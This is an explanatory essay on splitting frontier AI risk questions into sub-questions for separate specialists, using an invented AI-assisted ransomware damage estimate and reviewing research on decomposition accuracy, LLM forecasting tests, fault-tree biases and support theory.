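# Splitting a Frontier AI Risk Question into Narrow Questions for Separate Specialists

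## What does it mean to split a risk question among specialists?

Splitting a risk question means replacing one broad question with several narrow ones, called sub-questions, and calculating the broad answer from the narrow answers. Engineers have worked this way for half a century. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) traces the practice to the Reactor Safety Study of 1975, in which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission broke catastrophic reactor failure down into smaller events and estimated the probability of each. People who assess frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems currently available, have begun to do the same because many of their questions span several fields. Someone who knows what an AI system can do may know nothing about how criminals organise themselves, and neither a programmer nor a police officer is likely to know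 what an attack costs its victim. The sub-questions therefore tend to go to different specialists.

### One question in four parts

Suppose a government wants to know the expected damage that AI-assisted ransomware will do to small firms each year. Ransomware is software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. The expected damage is the average over all the ways the year could go, weighted by their probabilities. An assessor can calculate it from four numbers. The figures below are invented round numbers, chosen to keep the arithmetic simple.

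| Sub-question | Invented answer |
|---|---|
| How many attackers use AI for this? | 200 |
| How many attempts does each make in a year? | 500 |
| What is the chance that an attempt succeeds? | 2% |
| How much damage does a success do? | $50,000 |

If 200 attackers each make 500 attempts a year, they make 100,000 attempts in total. If 2% of those succeed, there are 2,000 successes, and at $50,000 of damage per success, the expected yearly damage is $100 million. This multiplication is correct only if each number is the right kind of average. The 2%, for example, has to be an average over attempts. If the attackers who make the most attempts are also the most skilled, an average over attackers will be lower, and the damage estimate will be too small.

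AI causes only part of the $100 million in damage, since some of these criminals would have attacked anyway. To find the uplift (the increase in an attacker's success, speed or reach from using AI), the assessor has to repeat the calculation for a world without AI. Suppose that world has 100 attackers who each make 250 attempts with a 1% chance of success, and each success does the same damage as before. The total is then $12.5 million, and AI accounts for the other $87.5 million. AI doubles three of the numbers in this example, which together makes the damage eight times as large. The numbers for a world without AI are getting harder to estimate. As Jackson and colleagues point out, criminals now use AI in ways that leave no obvious trace, and the common databases of software vulnerabilities do not usually record whether AI played a part.

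Real assessments work much like this example, but with ranges instead of single figures. Factor Analysis of Information Risk, which Jackson and colleagues call the most mature earlier attempt to quantify cyber risk, has three main factors: how often attackers strike, how vulnerable the target is and how much it loses. Analysts estimate a probability distribution for each factor. A computer then draws a value from each distribution, combines the values, and repeats this many times to produce a distribution of possible losses. SaferAI, an AI risk management organisation, models AI-assisted cyber attacks using nearly the same four parts as the example here.

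### Hazard, risk and the rules for combining probabilities

Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, use "hazard" for the source of a risk and "harm" for the bad outcome that results. Risk is the combination of a harm's probability and its severity, a definition that comes from the safety standard ISO/IEC Guide 51. A more general standard, ISO 31000, defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, which includes good effects as well as bad ones. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, prefer the safety definition for frontier AI, where the aim is to protect people.

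In the ransomware case, an AI system's skill at writing malicious code is a hazard, not itself a risk. Nobody can tell from a high score on a test of that skill how many firms will lose their files. Touzet and colleagues complain that published estimates mostly stop at such scores, which should be inputs to a risk model. They define risk modelling as both building scenarios, which lay out the steps from hazard to harm, and estimating how likely and how damaging those steps are.

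The probabilities of the steps combine by a fixed rule. A conditional probability is the probability of one event given that another has happened, and "P(B given A)" stands for the probability of B in the cases where A occurs. For three events the chain rule is:

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B)

The 2% chance of success in the example could come from such a chain. Suppose the attacker has a 10% chance of getting into the firm's network (A). Attackers who get in reach the files that matter 50% of the time (B), and 40% of the firms where they reach those files have no usable backup (C). The chance of success is then 0.10 × 0.50 × 0.40 = 0.02, or 2%.

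The chain rule holds whether or not the events are independent. When a calculation that uses it goes wrong, it is often because someone answered a slightly different question. Suppose the assessor asks a backup specialist what share of small firms have no usable backup, and the specialist says 20%. That may be true of small firms in general, but firms that let attackers in are often careless about backups too, and among those firms the figure is 40%. Using 20% as the last probability lowers the calculated chance of success to 1% and the $100 million to $50 million, although no specialist has made a mistake. The words "given A and B" are easily dropped when the person who built the model passes the question to a specialist.

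Events that must all happen combine by AND, as in the chain above. Where any one of several events would be enough, they combine by OR:

P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B)

An attacker might get into the network through a deceptive email, which works on 7% of attempts, or with a stolen password, which works on 5%. If both would work on 2% of attempts, the chance that at least one works is 7 + 5 − 2, or 10%. Without the subtraction, the assessor would count the overlap twice. A fault tree is a diagram built from these two operations, drawn as AND gates and OR gates. It works back from an accident to the combinations of smaller failures that could cause it. An event tree works forward from a first event through the successes and failures that may follow.

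An assessor could instead ask an analyst for the total. If the analyst answers the ransomware question with "$60 million", that is a direct estimate, while the $100 million is a decomposed estimate. A decomposed estimate takes more people and more time, so an assessor who wants it for its accuracy needs some reason to expect it to be more accurate than a direct one. Comparing the two is fair only if the people on both sides are about equally able and have the same evidence. Even then, the distinction is a little blurred, because an analyst who gives a direct estimate may have mentally estimated the parts and multiplied them.

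### Three things that "splitting" can mean

"Splitting" can refer to three different practices, and arguments about whether it works often switch between them. An analyst who estimates all four numbers alone has split only the question. An assessor who gives each number to a different specialist has also divided the work among people, but those specialists might still meet, read the same evidence and argue about each other's figures. If the assessor instead keeps the specialists apart and shows each of them only their own sub-question, the assessor has split the information too.

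It matters which of these is going on, because specialists can mean different things by the same word. Suppose a criminologist counts as an "attacker" anybody who has ever tried to use ransomware, and reports 2,000 of them. A network specialist, asked how many attempts an attacker makes in a year, thinks of professional gangs and says 500. The product is a million attempts, ten times the number in the example, though both answers are defensible. An analyst working alone is unlikely to make this mistake, since one person tends to use a word consistently. Specialists at a shared table have a good chance of noticing it, but those in separate rooms have none unless whoever wrote the questions defined "attacker" for them.

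Four bodies of work are relevant to whether splitting is a good idea, and they differ in what is split. One, factored cognition, is a proposal for solving problems by dividing the reasoning into small tasks, each done by a worker who sees little of the rest. The table gives the usual pattern in each, though individual studies vary.

| | Question | People | Information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting experiments | Split | Usually not split: one person answers every part | Not split |
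| Nuclear panels | Split | Split by technical field, often with several experts on each question | Mostly not split: panel members share evidence and reasons |
| AI risk models | Split | Partly split: one panel may answer several parts | Seldom split on purpose |
| Factored cognition | Split | Split among human or AI workers | Split by design |

Evidence about one of these practices does not transfer to another. If people in an experiment estimate better when they break a question up for themselves, that supports the approach of the analyst with the spreadsheet. Four strangers with one part each might not do as well, because the person in the experiment carried everything learned on one part over to the next. Similarly, a nuclear panel that reaches sensible numbers after days of discussion is weak evidence about workers who are not allowed to talk to each other. If those isolated workers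 fail at a task, a panel that meets might still manage it.

### Why assessors split at all

The most obvious reason to split a risk question is that few people have the expertise to answer all of it. Jackson and colleagues drew on a workshop of 22 specialists in AI safety, cybersecurity, risk modelling and governance. The participants thought that people with deep knowledge of a hazard are scarce, and that people who also understand AI development well enough are scarcer still. They also thought that a meaningful estimate needs both kinds of knowledge, which makes it harder to solve the problem by dividing the work. Some sub-questions do fall within a single field. For example, an insurer can say what a ransomware attack costs a small firm without knowing anything about AI. But judging how much a particular AI system raises the attack's chance of success takes knowledge of both fields, however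 finely the assessor divides the question, and this judgement is usually the main purpose of the exercise. The remedy may be to assign that question to two people, one from each field.

Assessors also split a risk question so that other people can check each part of the model. Given only a total of $60 million, a reader can only trust the analyst or not. If the four numbers behind the total are shown, a critic can dispute one without rejecting the others, or vary each to see which affects the total most. Different parts can also draw on different evidence. An incident database might supply the damage per attack, and an uplift study, in which some participants have the AI system and others do not, can test the chance of success directly. When a more capable system comes out, the assessor knows which numbers to revisit. Touzet and colleagues outline an arrangement that depends on the parts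 being visible. Developers build the risk models, independent experts audit them, and regulators compare the results with a level of risk that society has agreed to tolerate.

More detail helps an audit only up to a point. Auditors can inspect every input to a forty-input model, but all forty may still be guesses. Participants in the workshop doubted that finer models are worth having while there is so little data, and Jackson and colleagues warn of a "false sense of accuracy" in results that change greatly with poorly grounded assumptions.

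Secrecy is another reason, because a full account of how an attack would succeed, with the weakest defences marked, would be useful to attackers. The workshop's participants favoured tiered disclosure, in which general findings circulate widely but detailed scenarios and parameter values go only to trusted technical bodies. Song, Xue and colleagues (2025) raise a similar worry in *Singapore Consensus*, a research agenda from a 2025 conference in Singapore. They think developers have an interest in warning each other about dangerous capabilities, but that methods for drawing more dangerous capabilities out of a system could be sensitive to share.

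These reasons support different kinds of splitting. Wanting something to audit is a reason to split the question, which a lone analyst could do. The shortage of experts is a reason to divide the questions among several people. Only secrecy is a reason to split the information, and it requires only that few people see the whole. An assessor who keeps specialists apart when the material is harmless, perhaps because separate questionnaires are easier to administer, accepts the drawbacks of separation without the benefit of secrecy.

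### What European rules ask for

Developers of the most advanced AI models now have a regulatory reason to do some of this work. The European Union's AI Act obliges them to assess and mitigate "systemic" risks, and a code of practice sets out one way to comply. Independent experts prepared the code, which the European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) describes as voluntary and says was published on 10 July 2025. The signatories include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. xAI has signed only the safety and security chapter, which is the relevant one here and applies only to the few providers of the most advanced models. On 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Office gained the power to enforce the Act's obligations on general-purpose models. It sent developers its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers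 from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* commits signatories to three steps that resemble the procedure described above. For each systemic risk they identify, they develop scenarios of how it might occur (Measure 2.2). They then model the risk based on those scenarios, using "at least state-of-the-art risk modelling methods" (Measure 3.3). Finally, they estimate the probability and severity of the harm (Measure 3.4). Every signatory must cover large-scale cyber attacks, among other risks.

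The chapter does not name a modelling method. Its glossary describes risk modelling as a structured process for specifying the pathways by which a risk might occur. This suggests breaking the risk into steps, but no measure requires a developer to put a probability on each step or give different steps to different people. Expert interviews and panels appear only as examples of ways to gather background information. For model evaluations, which test what an AI system can do, the chapter leans towards mixing specialists, since the teams must combine technical expertise with knowledge of the hazard. A developer may report the final estimate as a range of probabilities against a range of damage in euros, or as a single word such as "moderate" or "critical".

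Much therefore depends on the meaning of "state of the art", which the glossary does not settle. It defines the state of the art as the forefront of research, governance and technology that goes beyond best practice, and best practice as whatever the providers of these models accept as best at the time. *Determining the State of the Art in General-Purpose AI Risk Management* (Eder, Oueslati and colleagues, 2026) is a policy memo on this gap. The Future Society (2026), an organisation that worked on the memo, says the Act and the code leave open what makes a practice state of the art, who has to be involved in deciding, and how to settle competing claims. In its view, the state of the art is best understood as a process that the wider community of experts carries forward. That may well be right, but a developer would still not know which method to use this year.

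The developer also has no agreed practice in the field to follow. Song and colleagues noted in 2025 that few people assessing AI yet used the standard techniques of other industries, such as probabilistic risk assessment, event trees and the Delphi method, in which experts answer in rounds and revise after seeing each other's reasons. In September 2026, Jackson and colleagues still found no consensus on what the state of the art in AI risk modelling is, or on whether fault trees, event trees or some other structure suits a given risk. They add that when two groups model the same scenario with different structures, comparing the results is itself a problem. Regulators already face a version of this problem with biological risks. GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* finds developers' evaluations hard to compare because their methods, baselines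 and reporting formats all differ.

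## Does splitting a question make the estimate more accurate?

Researchers have compared decomposed estimates with direct ones since the 1970s. Hardly any of their questions concern AI, because a fair test needs answers that somebody can check. Splitting helps a great deal with some kinds of question, makes little difference with others, and sometimes makes the estimate worse.

### Guessing quantities from an almanac

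Armstrong, Denniston and Gordon (1975), in *The Use of the Decomposition Principle in Making Judgments*, gave 151 students up to five questions with known answers. One was how many packs of Polaroid colour film Americans used in 1970. About half the students answered directly. The others estimated the US population, the average family size, the share of families with a camera, the share of those families with a Polaroid, the number of packs each owner used and the share of film that was colour. The researchers had written these sub-questions without knowing the true answer, and they combined the students' estimates themselves.

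They scored each estimate by dividing the larger of the estimate and the true value by the smaller. A perfect answer scores 1, and an answer five times too high or too low scores 5. Three groups of students took part, which gave 13 comparisons. The decomposed version had a worse median score in only one comparison (6.0 against 5.9), and it was better by a statistically significant margin in nine.

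The gain was largest where the students knew least. Most of them could already guess the number of American families to within about 40%, so splitting could barely help. On the weight of tobacco the country produced, 64% of direct estimates were wrong by a factor of ten or more, compared with 20% of those made by splitting the question. The hardest question was how many postcards Philadelphia pupils had sent to a radio contest. Splitting cut the median error from a factor of 831 to 148 in one group and from 351 to 185 in another, but the estimates were still too inaccurate to be useful.

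Armstrong and colleagues (1975) concluded that splitting improves accuracy in most situations. MacGregor and Armstrong (1994) narrowed that claim in *Judgmental Decomposition*. They expected splitting to help only with quantities that are both very large and uncertain, because few people have a feel for numbers in the tens of millions. For example, the 1975 paper misprinted the number of postcards as 66.5 billion instead of 66.5 million, and later papers repeated the error.

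Their experiment had 280 participants, 10 problems and 1,078 estimates. The table gives the geometric mean of the error ratios for each problem.

| Quantity | Digits in true answer | Direct | Decomposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| US car accidents per year | 8 | 93.3 | 1.9 |
| World wheat production, in bushels | 10 | 45.7 | 6.9 |
| Area of the US, in square miles | 7 | 33.9 | 1.7 |
| Pairs of athletic shoes made per year | 8 | 20.0 | 15.9 |
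| Pairs of men's trousers made per year | 9 | 17.4 | 10.0 |
| Circulation of *TV Guide* | 8 | 7.8 | 11.0 |
| US bank failures | 4 | 10.5 | 19.5 |
| Argentine immigrants to the US per year | 4 | 4.9 | 46.8 |
| Circumference of a 50-cent coin, in inches | 1 | 1.8 | 1.4 |
| Number of US presidents | 2 | 1.2 | 1.4 |

Splitting the question improved the estimates for five of the six large quantities but made them worse for three of the four small ones. MacGregor and Armstrong describe the typical gain on the large quantities as about 20-fold, but they calculated that figure by subtracting one error ratio from the other. Dividing the ratios gives a median gain of about fourfold. They found the same pattern when they reanalysed a 1988 experiment. Splitting reduced the median error ratio from 99.3 to 3.0 for six large, uncertain quantities, but raised it from 1.8 to 2.3 for five ordinary ones.

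Splitting seems to prevent wild guesses, but it did not make people precise. Across the ten problems, 10.9% of direct estimates and 9.0% of decomposed ones came within 10% of the truth. Both groups had expected to do far better, though the group that split the problems was slightly less overconfident.

These results are fairly encouraging for someone estimating the yearly damage from ransomware, because the $100 million in the invented example is a nine-digit number that most people would be very unsure about. The digit rule is crude, however, since a distance has more digits in inches than in miles. MacGregor and Armstrong expected people to struggle equally with very small numbers, such as one in ten million, which many AI risk questions require, but they did not test any.

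### Why errors in the parts partly cancel

The usual explanation for the gains is that errors in the parts partly cancel, as Ravinder, Kleinmuntz and Dyer worked out for probabilities in 1988. If one part is 20% too high and another is 20% too low, their product is only 4% too low. But errors can also compound. MacGregor and Armstrong point out that two parts that are both 20% too high give a product that is 44% too high (1.2 × 1.2 = 1.44).

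With errors as large as those in the table, it is easier to count in powers of ten. An error of 1.0 then means a factor of ten and an error of 0.4 means a factor of about 2.5. When an assessor multiplies the parts, errors measured in this way simply add up. Suppose there are n parts, each with a standard error (roughly, the typical size of its error) of s, and r is the correlation between the errors in any two parts. The standard error of the product is then:

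s × √(n × (1 + (n − 1) × r))

Suppose a direct estimate of a quantity has a standard error of 1.0 on a log10 scale, which is a factor of ten. An assessor instead splits the quantity into three factors and estimates each with a standard error of 0.4. If the errors are independent, the product has a standard error of 0.69, or a factor of about five. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the standard error is 0.98, almost the same as for the direct estimate. If the correlation is 1, the standard error is 1.2, and the direct estimate is more accurate.

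Correlated errors are easy to produce. An analyst who overrates AI will probably overestimate how many attackers use it, how often they attack and how often they succeed. An analyst's errors can be correlated even when the events themselves are independent. The formula also assumes that each error is as likely to be high as low. If everybody underestimates every part, averaging over more people will not correct the error.

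The combined error also grows with the number of parts. Six factors with independent errors of 0.4 each give a combined error of 0.98, the same as three factors with correlated errors of the same size. Splitting more finely therefore makes the estimate more accurate only if the parts keep getting easier to estimate.

The question about Argentine immigrants met neither condition, because the answers to each part varied as much as the answers to the whole question and the errors were not independent. As a result, the middle half of the decomposed estimates spanned more than two powers of ten, compared with one for the direct estimates. One of the parts was the US population, which the median participant got wrong by a factor of two. In practice, an assessor would look that up. *Divide and Conquer* (Henrion, Fischer and Mullin, 1993) gave its participants the population, and they reported that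 the parts were easier to estimate than the whole.

### Splitting judgements of probability

Experiments in which people state probabilities are closer to what a risk assessor does, but their results are less consistent. In some of these experiments, people give a probability distribution for an unknown quantity. Hora, Dodd and Hora found in 1993 that splitting made these estimates more accurate for three quantities, including a drugstore chain's sales in Hawaii. MacGregor and Armstrong count this as support for their own rule because all three true values had at least eight digits.

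Kleinmuntz, Fennema and Peecher (1996), in *Conditioned Assessment of Subjective Probabilities*, also found a gain in accuracy. In two experiments, graduate business students answered 32 general knowledge questions, either directly or by way of a related event. An analyst could use the second method to estimate whether a ransomware victim will pay. Suppose the analyst judges that 60% of victims have a usable backup, that 10% of those will pay, and that 70% of the rest will. The chance of payment is then 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.70, or 34%.

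The students' calculated answers were more accurate than their direct ones, and more consistent when students retook the questionnaire. The study attributes this to averaging, which reduces random errors and moderates overly extreme judgements. In the ransomware case, a ten-point error in any one of the three inputs changes the total by at most six points, and the total always lies between 10% and 70%.

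Wright, Saunders and Ayton (1988), in *The consistency, coherence and calibration of holistic, decomposed and recomposed judgemental probability*, found no gain in accuracy from splitting questions. They asked 36 participants to forecast real events, including compound events, in which several things all have to happen. They also calculated the probabilities of these compound events from the participants' judgements of the separate events. The calculated forecasts were no better calibrated than the direct ones, and no better at distinguishing events that happened from those that did not.

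The kind of splitting may explain some of the disagreement, because a weighted average moderates extreme answers and a product of probabilities does not. A more likely explanation is that splitting a question does little to make it easier to judge. Wright and colleagues found, to their surprise, that people forecast compound events directly about as well as they forecast simple ones.

### When splitting does harm

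The same reasoning suggests that splitting could make an estimate worse if the parts are harder to judge than the whole. Goodwin and Wright warned in 1993 that sub-questions can be more complicated or less familiar than the original question, and that answering many of them is tiring. For example, an insurance analyst who sees the total losses from ransomware every year may have a reasonable sense of next year's figure, but may never have thought about how often an attacker already inside a network reaches the files that matter.

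Splitting can also introduce a bias or add to an existing one. Belli, Schwarz and colleagues, in *Decomposition Can Harm the Accuracy of Behavioural Frequency Reports*, asked 87 people how many telephone calls they had made at work over either a week or six months. Some got a single question and others got the question in pieces. Splitting increased over-reporting in every comparison. Because these errors all ran in the same direction, they did not cancel when the pieces were added up.

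Reviewers of this research have reached rather different conclusions. Lawrence and colleagues, in a 2006 review that the blogger niplav (2024) quotes at length, were surprised at how little research there was, with only a few studies comparing split forecasts with those of a control group. The results they describe favoured splitting, but these concerned time series, where a forecaster might estimate the trend and the seasonal pattern separately. Many others had proposed splitting on faith that it must help, or because they wanted an audit trail.

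A later review by Armstrong, Green and Graefe is much more positive. According to Tessier and Armstrong (2015), in *Decomposition of Time-Series by Level and Change*, the review found that splitting improved accuracy in all 16 studies it covered, and reduced error by an average of 35% in the eight that measured the reduction. This is hard to reconcile with the results of Wright and colleagues, or with the results for small quantities in Armstrong's own 1994 experiment. However, a study can show an overall gain even if splitting made some of its estimates less accurate.

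The 35% figure also mixes different things. Tessier and Armstrong report a similar reduction in their own test, which forecast sales in the US hotel industry as a current level plus a change. But both sets of forecasts they compared were split this way, and the better set started from a more accurate estimate of the current level, which they got by averaging a government survey with a statistical model. This is good evidence that averaging two estimates of a part helps, and that splitting lets a forecaster use better data where it exists, but it provides little evidence on whether people's judgements improve when they answer in pieces.

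### Tests on language models

Language models have made these comparisons much easier, since a researcher can ask the same model a question both whole and split into steps. In an early test, niplav tried both methods with GPT-4 on 100 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. The test used a log score, which depends on the probability a forecaster gave to what happened, and closer to zero is better. Multiplying the probabilities of a chain of necessary steps gave a score of −0.206, against −0.439 for direct answers.

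The direct prompt, however, told GPT-4 to give only a number, while the other prompt had it write out its reasoning. niplav, who had given direct estimation a 75% chance of winning, suspected that the extra thinking explained the result. Another possible explanation is that a method may score well just by pushing probabilities down, because only about 30% of yes-or-no questions on Metaculus resolve "yes".

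A larger experiment found no clear benefit. Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities*, tested 38 prompts on four models with 100 questions. They used the Brier score, the average squared gap between the forecast and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not). Lower is better, and always forecasting 50% scores 0.25. Asking a model to break the event into parts raised the score by 0.007, asking for a Fermi estimate (a rough calculation from several guessed quantities) raised it by 0.008, and asking it to split the time period lowered it by 0.008. None of these changes was statistically significant.

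Superforecasters, who are generalists with a measured record of accurate forecasts, wrote a related prompt that told the model to think of two or three related statements, judge the odds if each were true, and then give a final answer. This prompt made the forecasts clearly less accurate, raising the Brier score by 0.023. The models in these experiments are now old, and they answered without searching for evidence. Still, the results suggest that a model gains little from being told to think in parts.

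Systems built around splitting have done better in 2026. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026) tested one on 500 questions. An AI agent wrote a few sub-questions for each, and GPT-5 researched and forecast them without being told the main question. Gemini 3 Pro then read everything and gave the final forecast. With sub-questions, the Brier score fell from 0.141 to 0.132. When the researchers repeatedly redrew the questions at random, the version with sub-questions scored better in 94.4% of the samples.

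Some of that gain may not come from splitting, because the version with sub-questions drew on extra research done two days later. Gemini also judged the total instead of calculating it, so this was not strictly a decomposed estimate. The improvement came entirely from calibration. With sub-questions, the forecasts were slightly worse at separating events that happened from events that did not.

Cao, Du and colleagues (2026), in *From Narrative to Auditable Forecasts*, used a formula to combine the parts. Their agent calculates a starting probability from a mathematical model, then looks for factors that the model leaves out and gives each one a multiplier for the odds. If the starting probability is 20%, the odds are 1 to 4, and a factor that doubles them makes them 1 to 2, or 33%. On questions from the prediction market Polymarket, GPT-5.4 had a Brier score of 0.1225 with this method and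 0.1342 when it searched and reasoned freely. On Kalshi, another prediction market, the scores were 0.0870 and 0.1028.

Much of the accuracy probably comes from the starting model. On 369 questions about whether a value would pass some threshold, the starting probability alone scored 0.0980, and adding the factors improved this only to 0.0938. To test the formula itself, Cao and colleagues had the agent weigh the same kinds of factors in prose. This scored 0.0815, compared with 0.0764 for the formula, on just 37 events. They also found that the agent sometimes missed factors that were visible only when several sources were combined, such as companies in one industry moving together.

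The best-controlled of these tests splits up the evidence but not the question. *LEAP* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which each call to a language model includes the full question and a single piece of evidence. The model rates how strongly that piece supports each answer, and a formula combines the ratings with a prior, meaning a probability set before looking at the evidence. Compared with giving the same model all the evidence at once, splitting improved the Brier score for three of five models, made no real difference for the fourth and was slightly worse for the fifth.

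On a subset of questions that Chen and colleagues studied more closely, splitting lowered the score from 0.269 to 0.206, where lower is better. Giving the undivided version the same prior and about the same amount of computation brought its score to 0.250, so most of the gain came from handling the evidence separately and combining it by formula. The gain depended on using the prior and on counting pieces of evidence from the same source only once. Without the prior, the split version scored 0.281, worse than reading everything together. Without the rule about sources, it scored 0.230 and its forecasts became overconfident, as one would expect if the same error enters the calculation several times.

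### One person usually answered every part

In most of these experiments, one person or model answered all the sub-questions, so they tested splitting the question but not dividing it among specialists. Most of the human participants were also students with no special knowledge of the subject.

Dividing the work among specialists could work better or worse than these results suggest. Specialists should make smaller errors on their own parts, and people with different backgrounds may be less likely to share a bias. If specialists reduced the error in each of the three factors from 0.4 to 0.3, and their errors were independent, the standard error of the product would fall from 0.69 to 0.52. But specialists may understand the same word differently, as with the two meanings of "attacker" in the ransomware example, and a single such mistake could add more error than their expertise removes.

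The test by Bosse and colleagues comes closest to a division of labour, since GPT-5 was not told what its sub-forecasts were for. But one model answered all the sub-questions, so all the answers relied on the same knowledge and had the same blind spots. MacGregor and Armstrong suggested in 1994 that a forecaster could give the parts of a problem to different experts, but they did not try it.

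## Does the way a question is split change the answer?

An assessor can nearly always split the same question in more than one correct way. For instance, the chance that a ransomware attempt succeeds is the sum of its chances over the different routes into a network, counting any overlap only once. It is also the product of the attacker's chances of completing each necessary step, given the earlier ones. Both calculations would give the same answer if people's judgements were consistent, but they often differ. People tend to give a higher total when they judge the separate ways something could happen than when they judge it as a whole. Critics say that splitting a question into a chain of necessary steps lowers the estimate, though there is less evidence for that.

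### A car that will not start

In the classic study, *Fault Trees* (1978, reprinted in 2012), the psychologists Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein showed people a fault tree of the reasons why a car might not start. They asked them to imagine 100 trips delayed by at least a minute because the car wouldn't start, and to divide those delays among the branches of the tree. The full tree had six named branches and a seventh for "all other problems". Two more groups saw trees without three of the named branches. The psychologists told everyone that the named branches probably didn't cover all possibilities, which was why they had included the last one.

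| Branch | Full tree (93 people) | First pruned tree (29 people) | Second pruned tree (26 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battery | 26.4% | 43.2% | removed |
| Starting system | 19.5% | removed | 35.7% |
| Fuel system | 19.3% | 30.9% | removed |
| Ignition system | 14.4% | removed | 34.3% |
| Engine | 7.6% | 11.6% | removed |
| Mischief | 5.1% | removed | 7.3% |
| All other problems | 7.8% | 14.0% | 22.7% |
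| *Consistent answer for "all other"* | | *46.8%* | *61.1%* |

People who saw the full tree attributed 39.0% of failures to the starting system, the ignition and mischief. People who did not see those branches should have added that 39.0% to "all other problems". The group with the first pruned tree added 6.2 percentage points, about a sixth of what was missing, and the group with the second added a little over a quarter. Both groups assigned the rest to the branches they could still see. The battery's share rose from 26.4% to 43.2%, although people had no new information about batteries.

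A second study found the same pattern, and also that people who saw a pruned tree thought starting failures as a whole were less likely. This is probably the worse error for someone assessing a risk, because a forgotten branch then lowers the estimate of the total risk as well as distorting the shares.

Expertise helped only partly. Fischhoff and colleagues repeated the test with professional mechanics who averaged about 15 years of experience. The 13 mechanics who saw the full tree put 6.0% of failures under "all other problems". The 16 who saw the first pruned tree put 21.5% there, but 44.1% would have been consistent with the full-tree group's answers. The researchers considered the mechanics almost as insensitive to the missing branches as the public. That seems slightly harsh, since the mechanics moved about 40% of the missing share to "all other problems" and the public moved only 16%,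 although the groups of mechanics were small. *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment*, a later study of the same bias, also found that people who knew more about a subject were less biased but still did not adjust fully.

These results show that people's answers depended on the tree they saw, but not which tree gave more accurate answers, because the standard for each pruned tree was what other people said about the full one.

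The psychologists also varied the full tree without removing anything. Adding detail under a branch made little difference, since people could judge how troublesome a branch was from its name alone. In another version, they split the ignition system into two branches, one for the coil and spark plugs and one for the distributor and wiring. People blamed a given set of problems for about 30% more failures when it appeared as two branches instead of one, for example 26 failures in 100 instead of 20. Similarly, an assessor who divides biological attacks into several branches but leaves cyber attacks as one could unintentionally make biology look more important.

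### Why people forget what is missing

At least three things could explain why people put too little under "all other problems". They may fail to think of the missing causes, which psychologists call a problem of availability. They may be unsure where a cause belongs, and so put a loose battery cable, for example, under whichever branch is visible. Or they may trust whoever drew the tree to have included everything important.

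Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, separated these explanations. They asked people to produce causes of a fault to see what came to mind, and to sort causes into categories to see which categories were ambiguous. They also varied how credible the story behind the tree was. Availability was the general problem, and ambiguity added to it wherever the designer had not removed it. Trust explained none of the effect, although people had clear expectations of what a credible tree looks like.

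A warning that the tree may be incomplete is therefore unlikely to be enough, and participants in the original experiment had already received one. Asking specialists to list the causes themselves before they see the assessor's list would probably help more. Splitting the work may make the problem worse if each specialist receives one named branch, because nobody is then responsible for considering "all other problems".

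### Support theory

The psychologists Tversky and Koehler offered a general explanation in *Support Theory* (1994). They proposed that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, so that two descriptions of one event can receive different probabilities. Each description has some "support", meaning the strength of the evidence that comes to mind for it. If H is the description in question and A is its alternative, the judged probability of H is:

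P(H rather than A) = s(H) / (s(H) + s(A))

Here s stands for support. The theory's main assumption is that spelling out what a description includes, which Tversky and Koehler call unpacking it, generally increases its support. If H covers two separate cases, H1 and H2, then:

s(H) ≤ s(H1) + s(H2)

Suppose an analyst is asked only whether attackers will get into a firm's network, and "they get in" has a support of 2 while "they are kept out" has a support of 8. (These numbers are invented, as nobody measures support directly in this way.) The judged probability of a break-in is 2/10, or 20%. If the question instead mentions "through a deceptive email or in any other way", the two parts might have a support of 1.5 each, which raises the probability to 3/11, or 27%. Spelling out the alternative has the opposite effect. If the question lists all the defences that could stop the attack and the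 support for "they are kept out" rises to 12, the probability falls to 2/14, or 14%.

The car experiment fits this account well. People gave a set of causes 46.8% of the blame when the tree listed most of them by name, but 14.0% when it grouped them all under "all other problems". Similarly, Tversky and Koehler found that people gave a higher probability to death from "heart disease, cancer, or other natural causes" than to death from "natural causes".

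Tversky and Koehler tested whether splitting a question raises estimates only because people read a list as a hint from the researcher about what matters. They asked people to take the last digit of their telephone number and estimate the percentage of couples with that many children. A random digit gives no such hint, but the average estimates for the different digits still added up to more than 100%. They also found that the effect was stronger when people judged probabilities than when they judged frequencies. This is a reason for an assessor to ask how many attempts in 100 succeed rather than ask for the chance that one does.

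Longer lists do not always produce higher totals. Support theory implies that when there are only two possibilities, their judged probabilities add up to 100%. In *The Relation between Probability and Evidence Judgment*, Idson, Krantz and colleagues found totals both above and below 100%, and an experiment from 1999 had already found totals below it. The theory therefore describes a common tendency, but an assessor cannot use it to calculate a correction.

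### A chain of necessary steps

Many AI risk models use chains, in which harm occurs only if every step happens. If a chain has six steps, each with a probability of 0.9 once the earlier ones have happened, the probability of harm is 0.9^6, or 0.53. If an analyst slightly underestimates every step, at 0.8, the result falls to 0.26.

Now suppose the assessor splits each step in two. The outcome is as likely as before, so each of the twelve new steps has a true probability of about 0.95. If the analyst still answers 0.8 every time, the product is 0.07. The analyst should give higher probabilities to smaller steps, but the product will be too low if the adjustment is too small.

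Support theory would predict this. An outcome that needs A, B and C fails to happen if any one of them fails. An assessor who adds a step to the chain therefore also lists another way the outcome could be avoided, and avoidance tends to seem more probable as that list gets longer.

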